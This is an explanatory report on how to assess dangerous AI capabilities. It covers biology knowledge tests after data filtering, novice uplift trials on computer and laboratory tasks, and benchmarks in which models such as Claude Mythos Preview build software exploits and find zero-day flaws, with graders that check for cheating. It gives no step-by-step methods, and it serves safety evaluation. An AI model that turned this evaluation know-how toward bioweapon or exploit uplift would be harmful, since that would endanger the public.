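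The team compiled a list of 6,178 specialist terms. The "strong" filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small program checked the flagged documents and restored about half. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, explains that everything except the data was identical, so the team can attribute differences between the models to the filtering. The filtered models had about the same general ability as the unfiltered one, averaging 55.5% and 57.9% on four tests, compared with 56.1%.

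The team then gave the models the WMDP biology questions in several forms. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that three other models answered from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 with the options scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

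In the last version, the model never saw the options together. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each one as an answer, corrected for length, and counted the most probable as its choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. This format removes many shortcuts, but it is still easier than answering freely because the model doesn't have to write anything.

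On the one-at-a-time version, which gives the clearest result, both filtered models were close to guessing and the unfiltered model was about 10 to 12 points ahead. That lead must come from the biology text, since the models were otherwise the same. It is also much smaller than the ordinary test suggests. The unfiltered model scored 28 points above chance on all 1,273 questions but only 11 points above on the one-at-a-time version. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ somewhat, but someone who saw only the 52.8% score on the full test would have overestimated what the model knew.

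The 405 shortcut questions are harder to interpret. The filtered models scored 49% and 57% on them despite having read little of the relevant biology, so models can earn much of the score without specialist knowledge. Yet filtering lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on these questions, compared with about nine on the other 868. If the shortcuts had nothing to do with biology, removing biology text should have made little difference. Perhaps the models used their knowledge to reject false options, or perhaps the unfiltered model had learned from the missing text what right answers in this field tend to sound like. In either case, an evaluator should report scores with and without such questions instead of silently dropping them.

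O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter had removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology. They further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that might teach hazardous biology. Scores on the 868 questions rose by 2.07 and 1.96 points, respectively, and the gap between the models stayed at just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

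The filter would have removed web pages quoting WMDP's questions as readily as it removed scientific papers, so these scores don't distinguish between a model having seen the questions and having seen the source material. Another part of the study avoids this problem by using 1,000 new multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered them once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt.

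EleutherAI reports that the filtered model scored close to chance from memory, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract. It lacked the facts but could use them once someone supplied them. The answer was in the abstract and the model mainly had to read it, so this doesn't count as success on a new case. Still, the result shows that a low score from memory doesn't predict what a model could do with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may offer little uplift in that situation, since a person could use the search tool without it.

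The models were small and not competitive with others of their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP, and gave none of the models the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. The study is still the best available evidence that a score on hazardous biology can reflect knowledge from source texts, and that the format of the test can make a model appear to have much more of that knowledge than it does.

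### Rewording the 200 questions

The developer in the example now rewords all 200 questions and their options, and has experts confirm that the facts and difficulty are unchanged.

| Questions | Correct in the original wording | Correct after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 60 leaked | 57 | 39 |
| 140 unleaked | 70 | 70 |
| All 200 | 127 (63.5%) | 109 (54.5%) |

The unleaked questions are the control. The model still gets 70 of them right after the rewording, so the new wording is apparently no harder. If that number had fallen to about 48, the same proportional drop as on the leaked questions, the developer would have had no good reason to blame memorization for the drop on the leaked ones.

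The model answered 18 of the leaked questions correctly only in their original wording. It had most likely memorized those questions and answers as text, so they should not count toward the field claim. They are also weak evidence for the supply claim, because a user is unlikely to phrase a request exactly as the test did. But another prompt may still draw out some of the 18 facts. If the answers are hazardous, the developer should try free-response and reversed questions before dismissing them.

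The model still gets 39 of the leaked questions right after rewording. By the earlier estimate, it would have answered about 30 correctly without any leak. It may have got the other nine or so right because the leaked questions taught it facts that it can now give in answer to other wordings, because the rewording was too light, or because the leaked questions were easier to begin with. The difference could also be luck, since a gap as large as the one between 65% and 50% would arise by chance about one time in 20 with groups of this size.

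Rewording therefore removed only 18 of the roughly 27 correct answers that came from the leak, so 54.5% still overestimates how well the model knows the field. The 50% on the unleaked questions remains the better estimate. For the supply claim, all 39 correct answers count, including any learned from the leaked test, if they are harmful and the model can write them out.

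## Comparing the model's help with what is already public

The developer in the example could also dismiss those 39 answers on the grounds that anyone could have found them with a search engine, so the model gave its user nothing that was hard to get. People often combine this objection with the one about memory, saying that the model only repeated its training data, which was public anyway. The two objections need separate answers because only the one about public sources is relevant to how much harm a recalled procedure can do.

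### Remembered answers and public answers

The memory objection is about how the model arrived at its answer. It is a good reason to discount a leaked answer when assessing the field and new-problem claims, but not when assessing the supply claim if the answer is itself the harmful information.

The availability objection concerns what the user could have done without the model. The model saves an hour for someone who would have found the instructions in that time anyway, but it may enable someone who would have given up after a week of searching to make an attempt they otherwise couldn't have made.

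| How the model got the answer | Easy to find elsewhere | Hard to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | A fact in every introductory textbook | A passage in an obscure report that has gone offline |
| By working it out | A calculation that many textbooks already print | A solution that nobody has published |

The model adds little when the answer is easy to find and may add a lot when it is hard to find, whether or not the model answered from memory. The objection that an answer was memorized is easy to confuse with the objection that it is already public, because a memorized text must have been in the training data, and much of that data was once public. But a text that was once public can still be hard for a particular person to find. The page may have disappeared, or it may be in a language the person can't read or use terms a beginner wouldn't think to search for.

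Let *s*₁ be the chance that a person completes a task with the model and their other resources, and *s*₀ the chance with the other resources alone. Uplift can be written as the difference *s*₁ − *s*₀ or the ratio *s*₁/*s*₀. Neither expression has a term for memorization. Public sources raise *s*₀ and so reduce uplift, but they eliminate it only if people do as well without the model as with it. The existence of a web page doesn't prove that they do, because this is a claim about people's performance.

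The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples the chance of success but adds only 0.3 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the chance by only 1.6 but adds 30 points. Marginal risk, the extra risk that a model creates beyond what already exists, also depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would cause, so a ratio from a trial may not match the ratio of real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a finding of fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

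### What developers and biosecurity researchers say

Some developers have built the availability objection into their policies. Amazon's threshold requires help that goes materially beyond public tools and research, while Reflection used a different baseline, comparing its Beam model with other open-weight models. If the baseline includes every model already released, a new model may add little even when the models together have added a lot. Five successive releases that each raised a novice's chance of success by 20% would multiply it by about two and a half, though no single release would look alarming.

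But developers don't treat public availability as a complete answer. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautionary safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since warned that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He is concerned about motivated people who lack the expertise to make much use of a library of specialist papers.

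Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* traces early skepticism about the risk to the idea that a chatbot could supply only what a search engine already offered. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, disagrees. He sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get all the information in one synthesized answer and trying to find the pieces yourself, probably without success.

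A harmless example shows why he might be right. Suppose someone wants to repair an antique clock, and everything they need is online, spread over a scanned manual, forum posts and a few videos. They still have to learn the mechanism's name before they can search for it, decide which of several conflicting instructions applies to their clock, and understand the vocabulary. A model can gather, select and explain the relevant pieces in a single reply. A person working alone could fail at any of these steps, so *s*₀ can be well below *s*₁ even if every piece is public.

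This reply shows that a model could add something, but not how much. It also holds only if the model selects the right pieces. A model that presented the wrong instructions for the clock as correct might leave the owner worse off than a slow search would.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts the reply for research and planning, where she says a language model can retrieve obscure details and connect ideas across disciplines faster than any literature search. But she argues that most of the difficult steps are physical and require equipment, manual skill and judgment from years of practice. She and Götting could agree that synthesizing information is real help and still disagree about the risk, if they disagree about whether a lack of information is what usually stops people.

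### Novices on computer-based tasks

The best evidence comes from trials in which some people use models and the internet while others use the internet alone. OpenAI and the research organization RAND published human studies of written plans and finding information in 2024, but these are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. Two newer studies appeared in February 2026.

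*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, with no laboratory work. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered questions in most of the sets, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding and design tasks, each person working either with models or without them throughout. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

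With models, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times what it was. The headline figure is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But the interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 is best read as one too, with the odds of a correct answer rising from about 1:19 to about 1:5. The gain is large, although novices with models still got most questions wrong.

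One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Beam scored 52%. SecureBio developed the test, which has 322 questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong and what to do about it. Each question presents several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Blind guessing would succeed at most about 6% of the time in the format Zhang and colleagues describe, which has four to ten statements per question.

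| Who answered | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22.2% |
| Novices with models and the internet | 27.7% |
| Recent models alone, early 2026 | 55–61% |

The score of 5.1% matters for the availability objection. These novices had up to an hour and a half per question and could use any website, yet they did no better than someone guessing on the shortest questions. A beginner can't readily find the knowledge the questions require in that time. The models had probably learned much of it from published sources, so knowledge can be public without being available to a particular person.

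The comparison with experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Experts answered without colleagues and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, much less than the novices had. The novices with models also attempted only 60 of the 322 questions. On a similar test of general molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

Leaked questions probably don't explain the virology result, since the test's answers were not public. Two of the other sets, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, were public, and some participants found the exact questions online. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at LAB-Bench answers. Human participants can contaminate a trial too, by finding test answers online, and this makes the internet-only group look more capable than it is.

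### When the novices already had the source

In one task, a long virology design exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key document, a published paper describing the underlying method. The group without models scored 58.2% and the group with them 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was the only one of the eight sets where the models brought no gain.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who were given the paper only had to read it, not search for it. If they are right, the result supports part of Götting's reply, because it implies that much of the models' value elsewhere came from finding the right source. The result also counts against another part of the reply, because the models' explanations added no measurable benefit once people had the paper.

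The evidence is weak, however. Only about 15 people did the exercise, and the organizers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. The models didn't automatically receive the paper, so the group using them may have had to reconcile the paper's contents with advice from a model that didn't have it. Some models also refused parts of the task. An evaluator could improve the exercise by adding a third group that receives the source document but no model. If that group did as well as the people using the model, the model would have helped mainly by finding the document.

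Data from the other tasks suggest that models help in a different way, by correcting major errors. When asked what had been most useful, 35% of participants named explanations of concepts, 25% named finding information and only 12% named spotting errors. But an AI annotator that compared the written responses found that major error correction was 37 percentage points more common with models. Lists of resources were 16 points more common, and there was no clear change in how often people did independent research. The interval around the 37-point figure runs from about 6 to 67 points, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that people may not notice the help that matters most.

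### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help with information leads to success at a laboratory bench. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, followed by 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

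The participants worked alone on five tasks that represented stages of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the organizers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

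The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with a substantial benefit, a substantial handicap or no effect.

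Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result, no significant difference, therefore doesn't show that the models don't help.

The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The model group also reached that goal about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

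After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models would multiply a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that language models provide any benefit. A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the researchers had committed to this analysis in advance.

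Participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available late in the trial. The developers' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off, so they can't explain the small benefit. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do. However, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

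### Why the two trials gave different answers

The trials differed mainly in what counted as success, and this explains the larger gain on the computer tasks better than model quality does. A novice can score on a written test by submitting the model's correct answer, but in a laboratory the novice also has to recognize the answer's importance, carry it out properly and get every other part of the work right. Both trials used mainly the same generation of systems, and Hong and colleagues chose theirs partly because they did well on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

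The internet-only groups also had very different amounts of time. Zhang's participants had 90 minutes for a virology question and made almost no progress, while Hong's had eight weeks and more than half learned to grow cells without a model. Public sources are a stronger substitute for a model when people have time to search, watch demonstrations and try again. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A model may mainly help patient people work faster.

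Some of the gap is arithmetical. When 55.3% of people succeed without a model, even a perfect model can't multiply the success rate by more than about 1.8, whereas a starting rate of 5% could rise twentyfold. The participants also differed: half of Hong's participants came from biological fields, while Zhang's question-answering group had no scientific background.

The Zhang result is more relevant to claims about what a novice can learn or put in writing. It shows large gains over web search on problems that include laboratory troubleshooting. The Hong result, which shows a modest and uncertain gain with models now more than a year old, is more relevant to claims about what a novice can physically produce. A developer who cites only the laboratory trial to dismiss a high knowledge score is using evidence for a different claim, as is a critic who predicts laboratory success from the written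 tests alone.

In both trials, the "internet only" group could use neither chatbots nor the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. That is a sensible baseline for measuring what language models have added collectively, but not what the newest model adds to a person's current resources. To judge one release, a developer would also need a comparison group that used the models already on the market.

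### Wrong advice and unwritten skill

Olvera would attribute the disappointing laboratory results to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing and can't easily write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship rather than from reading, even reading the entire internet. On this view, a model could correctly recall all the published instructions and still leave a novice unable to follow them.

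The DNA assembly task seemed to support this. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA, so most people seemed to have known what to use but failed at the lab work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the same records more closely. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so the researchers checked laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

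| Stage of the DNA task | Original count | After checking notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

So 31 people failed before their manual skill could affect the outcome. Choosing the pieces required no laboratory work, only comparing sequences that the organizers had supplied. The researchers read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Joe Torres, a senior member of the trial team, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

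The new count weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but doesn't overturn it. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate may also be too high for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may have been more careful at the bench too. The popularity of video demonstrations in the trial suggests that people needed to see techniques as well as read about them. But growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill, and Hong and colleagues were surprised by how many people managed it with only the internet.

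Some of the errors concerned a new combination of materials, so they aren't evidence that the models recalled information poorly. They still show why an evaluator has to check whether recalled information is correct. Under the supply claim, a fluent answer that gets an essential detail wrong should get credit only for the parts that are right. A beginner may not be able to tell which parts are right, but an expert might notice the mistake and use the rest.

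Wrong advice also offers little long-term reassurance, because it would stop holding novices back sooner than a lack of tacit knowledge would. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much less well. If the advice was bad in 2025 and is good now, the same novices might do better today, as far as their practical skill allows.

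Finding such errors takes a lot of work. METR (2026) asks how evaluators can find a model's wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. It puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, with a team of four working on it for more than a year, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. An evaluator who can't afford a trial could still copy one part of the SecureBio and RAND approach by identifying the decisions that require no manual skill, asking the model about each one as a novice would, and having experts check the advice.

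### Ten details that all have to be right

A high accuracy score can exaggerate how useful a remembered procedure is. Suppose a procedure depends on ten details, every one of them necessary, and a model recalls each correctly with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

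The model gets nine of the ten details right on average, which would be an excellent test score, but it supplies a complete and correct procedure only 35% of the time. If a procedure has *n* necessary details and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the chance that the whole procedure is correct is *p*ⁿ.

Independence is a strong assumption. A model may get every detail right because it remembers one source well, or get several wrong because it confuses two sources. With the same 90% accuracy per detail, the chance of a complete answer could in principle be anywhere from zero to 90%. When errors tend to occur together, it is usually above 35%. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, their pilot estimates implied that about 13% of the internet-only group would complete all three core tasks if success on each were independent. They assumed that people who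 did well at one task would tend to do well at another, which raised the figure to 18.8%.

Error correction changes the result much more. Let *d* be the chance that the user notices a wrong detail and replaces it with the right one. The chance that a detail ends up right is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. If the user corrects half of the errors, that chance rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance of a complete procedure rises from 35% to 60%.

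| Share of wrong details the user corrects | Chance each detail ends up right | Chance all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 95% | 60% |
| Four in five | 98% | 82% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that the user never replaces a correct detail with a wrong one. If someone catches half of the errors but also spoils 5% of the correct details, each detail ends up right 90.5% of the time and the chance of a complete procedure is only 37%, which removes almost all of the benefit. Novices may well both miss errors and spoil correct details. In Zhang's study, 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, but even when participants felt completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of the novices using them.

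Comparing answers from several models can help if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each recall a detail correctly 90% of the time, independently, and the user accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. The majority is right at least 97.2% of the time, which raises the chance of a complete procedure to about 75%. But if all three models learned the same error from the same web page, the user will accept that error.

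Laboratory work provides another kind of check, because the user can learn from a failed experiment that something is wrong, though not which of the ten details to change. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to diagnose such failures. A model that recalls 90% of a procedure and is also good at troubleshooting is therefore more dangerous than its recall alone suggests. When the failure is unfamiliar, recall isn't enough to diagnose it, and the new-problem claim applies.

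Public sources make the model less necessary, because a person could find the details without it, but they also make its recall more useful, because the person can check its answers against them. Looking up a named detail is usually much easier than discovering which details matter. A developer who argues that everything was already public should therefore consider what someone could do with the model and the public sources together.

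A small advantage over web search can also compound. If a novice using only a search engine gets each of the ten details right 80% of the time, they have an 11% chance of getting the complete procedure right. Someone who relies on the model and gets each detail right 90% of the time has a 35% chance, roughly triple. The advantage would disappear if both people could check every detail equally well against a reliable manual.

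Olvera applies the same multiplication to the physical work. Seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success give less than a 1% chance of completing the sequence, and she concludes that the odds remain extremely low even if a model helps with some of them. That is right for one person. If a model raised the chance of success on two of the steps to 90%, the chance of finishing would go from 0.8% to 2.5%, so 39 out of 40 attempts would still fail. But the success rate would also have tripled, and a government might reasonably care about that increase, as well as the low starting point, if the weapon could kill many people.

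## Known and undiscovered software vulnerabilities

Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions to find out whether novices could act on a model's advice. A cybersecurity evaluator can often check a model's attack in minutes by running it against the target program. The evaluator can also control how much memorized knowledge could help by choosing flaws written about before the model's training ended or flaws that nobody had yet reported.

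A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it, for example to run the attacker's programs on someone else's computer. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about. An N-day is already public, but some systems still have it because their owners haven't installed the patch that repairs it. Researchers often test an intermediate step called a proof of concept, which triggers the flaw and typically crashes the program. Turning a crash into an exploit can take much more work.

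### What a model could remember in each task

| Task | What the model could have memorized | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a published exploit | The whole answer | The model can supply a working attack on systems that still have the flaw |
| Build an exploit from a newly released patch | General methods and similar older flaws | The model can turn a public repair into a new attack |
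| Find an unknown flaw | General methods and similar older flaws | The model can find a weakness that nobody has reported, though it may be unable to exploit it |

Reproducing a published exploit supports the supply claim but provides little evidence about whether the model could attack anything else. The other two tasks support the new-problem claim, though the patch task does so only if the patch came out after the model's knowledge cutoff and the model has no internet access. Otherwise, the model might remember or download someone else's exploit. None of the tasks measures uplift.

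### Tests built on known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives an input that triggers it and has two hours to build an exploit, which it proves by retrieving a hidden flag. A second AI agent then reviews the attempt and rejects it if the model used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit.

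Rejecting a copied exploit is right when the claim is that a model can solve new problems, but wrong when the claim is that it can supply a working attack, because the attacker gets into the system either way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. Wang and colleagues inspected attempts by hand and found that models had usually switched to a more powerful flaw nearby, and had occasionally given up on the assigned flaw and searched for a new one. The gap between captures and successes therefore doesn't measure copying, and some of the rejected attempts are stronger evidence of ability than the accepted ones. These results came from systems with standard defenses turned off. With the defenses on, Mythos Preview's successes fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell to 21.

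In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much a published proof of concept helps. They ran 11 pairings of models and coding tools on 45 tasks, based on 40 known flaws in Windows and Linux. Each test required the model to control a value that changed on every run, so it could not pass by replaying an old result. The success rate was 7.5% without the published code and 22.8% with it. If the models had already remembered the code well, providing it should have made little difference, so the increase suggests that they mostly hadn't retained it or couldn't retrieve it.

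*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used similar randomization on 41 known V8 flaws and gave models the patch for each one. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18. The eight publicly available models together reached it on only one, and only when GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed values, and none of these submissions received credit. They report that models recalled general techniques rather than copying known exploits, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorization.

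Randomization can't rule out memorization, because a well-made exploit works out the changing values each time it runs, so a model that had memorized one could still pass. One case offers better evidence against copying. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes a flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the plan that the model could have learned from.

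### Why Anthropic turned to zero-days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and initially gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model scored near the maximum on most of the company's existing tests. They turned to new real-world tasks largely because tests on known vulnerabilities make it hard to tell whether a model is showing a new ability or remembering a solution.

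According to a footnote, when Mythos Preview was asked to exploit a set of known Linux kernel flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. The footnote has no details on how closely the model followed them or whether those exploits worked. An evaluator should discount these cases as evidence that the model can solve new problems, but any exploit that worked is still evidence that the model can supply working exploits.

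To look for zero-days, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check whether the reported flaws were real and important. They argue that a zero-day found this way can't have come from the training data, so the discovery must be genuine.

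They report thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a flaw in software for running virtual machines but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

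Readers could check very little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents. A hash lets Anthropic show later that it already had a document in April, but, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, it proves nothing about what the document contains. Anthropic has also published reports on individual flaws. One, *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src*, identifies the affected version and files of the FreeBSD operating system, so an outside expert can examine the claim.

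A model may draw on memorized knowledge even when it finds a zero-day. The April account describes a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found and exploited without human help. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a critical blog post, argues that the faulty code has the same origin as code that MIT fixed in 2007, and that the model merely retrieved the old fix. If the history is right, the training data may have contained a close variant of the answer. But the common origin doesn't prove that the model used the old fix, and the maintainers had missed the flaw for 17 years. A model that notices when one project lacks another's fix could be very useful to an attacker. The objection weakens the claim that the model reasoned from scratch more than the claim that it can find unreported flaws.

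Carlini and colleagues also tested known flaws, partly because they could safely publish the results. They gave the model 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those. The researchers concede that the model may have drawn on prior knowledge, but they doubt it did because its exploits for unknown flaws were similarly sophisticated. That similarity shows at most that the model didn't need to remember the answers. Outsiders also couldn't make the comparison while most of the exploits for unknown flaws were secret.

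### Anthropic's study of newly patched flaws

Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could build exploits from recent patches. Attackers have long located flaws by comparing a program before and after a patch, but the work was slow and specialized. The study covered 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and 21 flaws in the Windows kernel.

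| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Patches released in February and March 2026 | Flaws from January and February 2026 |
| Chosen to postdate the models' knowledge cutoffs? | Not stated | Yes, for every model tested |
| Material given to the model | The change to the source code, the component's name, a severity rating, and versions with and without the repair | The program files before and after the patch, tools' reconstructions of the code and its changes, and Microsoft's public advisory |
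| Flaws triggered by Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 18 of 21 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 full chains |
| Best result by another model | 2 exploits (Claude Opus 4.8) | No full chains |

In the Windows test, a full exploit chain took an account from few privileges to complete control of the machine. The models had no internet access in either test. For Firefox, the researchers also removed the maintainers' test for the repair, which could have shown a model how to trigger the flaw.

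An attempt got credit only for what the attack did, not for a convincing description of it. A Firefox exploit had to read a random secret from a file it wasn't supposed to be able to reach, and had to fail on the patched version of Firefox. For Windows, the grader rebuilt each submission, ran it from a low-privilege account on a fresh machine and checked whether that account had gained full control. A language model then looked for cheating and for exploits that used the wrong flaw.

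Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. In the Windows test, triggering 18 flaws cost roughly $2,200 in model usage, and the eight full chains cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues give no comparable costs for Firefox. They conclude that someone without specialized expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits. The results don't establish this, because experts built the test environment and supplied the tools, and the study included no novices.

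The Windows results are better evidence that the models can solve new problems, because the models could not have read about those flaws in training. The Firefox patches probably came after the training cutoffs too, since they had typically been public for only 19 days before release. But Xiao and colleagues don't say so, and an evaluator should check each date before giving the two results equal weight.

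Neither test covered a complete attack. The Firefox test used the component without the rest of the browser and its defenses. The Windows exploits worked only for someone who already had an account on the machine. A real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### What happens after the knowledge cutoff

If models succeeded mainly by remembering exploits, they should do worse on flaws published after their knowledge cutoff. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) compares results on 100 Linux kernel flaws, 58 patched before the model's cutoff and 42 after. The model was given each patch and had to trigger the flaw it fixed.

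| Model setting | Patch before the cutoff | Patch after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48.3% | 45.2% |
| XHigh | 58.6% | 52.4% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The older and newer flaws were similar in type, which makes the comparison fairer. Because there were so few flaws, each difference has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The result is evidence against the idea that memory explains most of the successes, but it does not rule out a considerable advantage on older flaws.

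Two earlier comparisons agree but add little evidence. *CyberGym* (2025) reports a limited effect in four models, each tested on more than 50 flaws from after its cutoff. *SEC-bench* (2025) found that models did not consistently do better on older flaws, but it used only 15 flaws from each period, so a single flaw changes the score by 6.7 percentage points. All three comparisons mainly test whether models can trigger or repair flaws. Memorized material might help more with building a complete exploit, because that takes many more steps.

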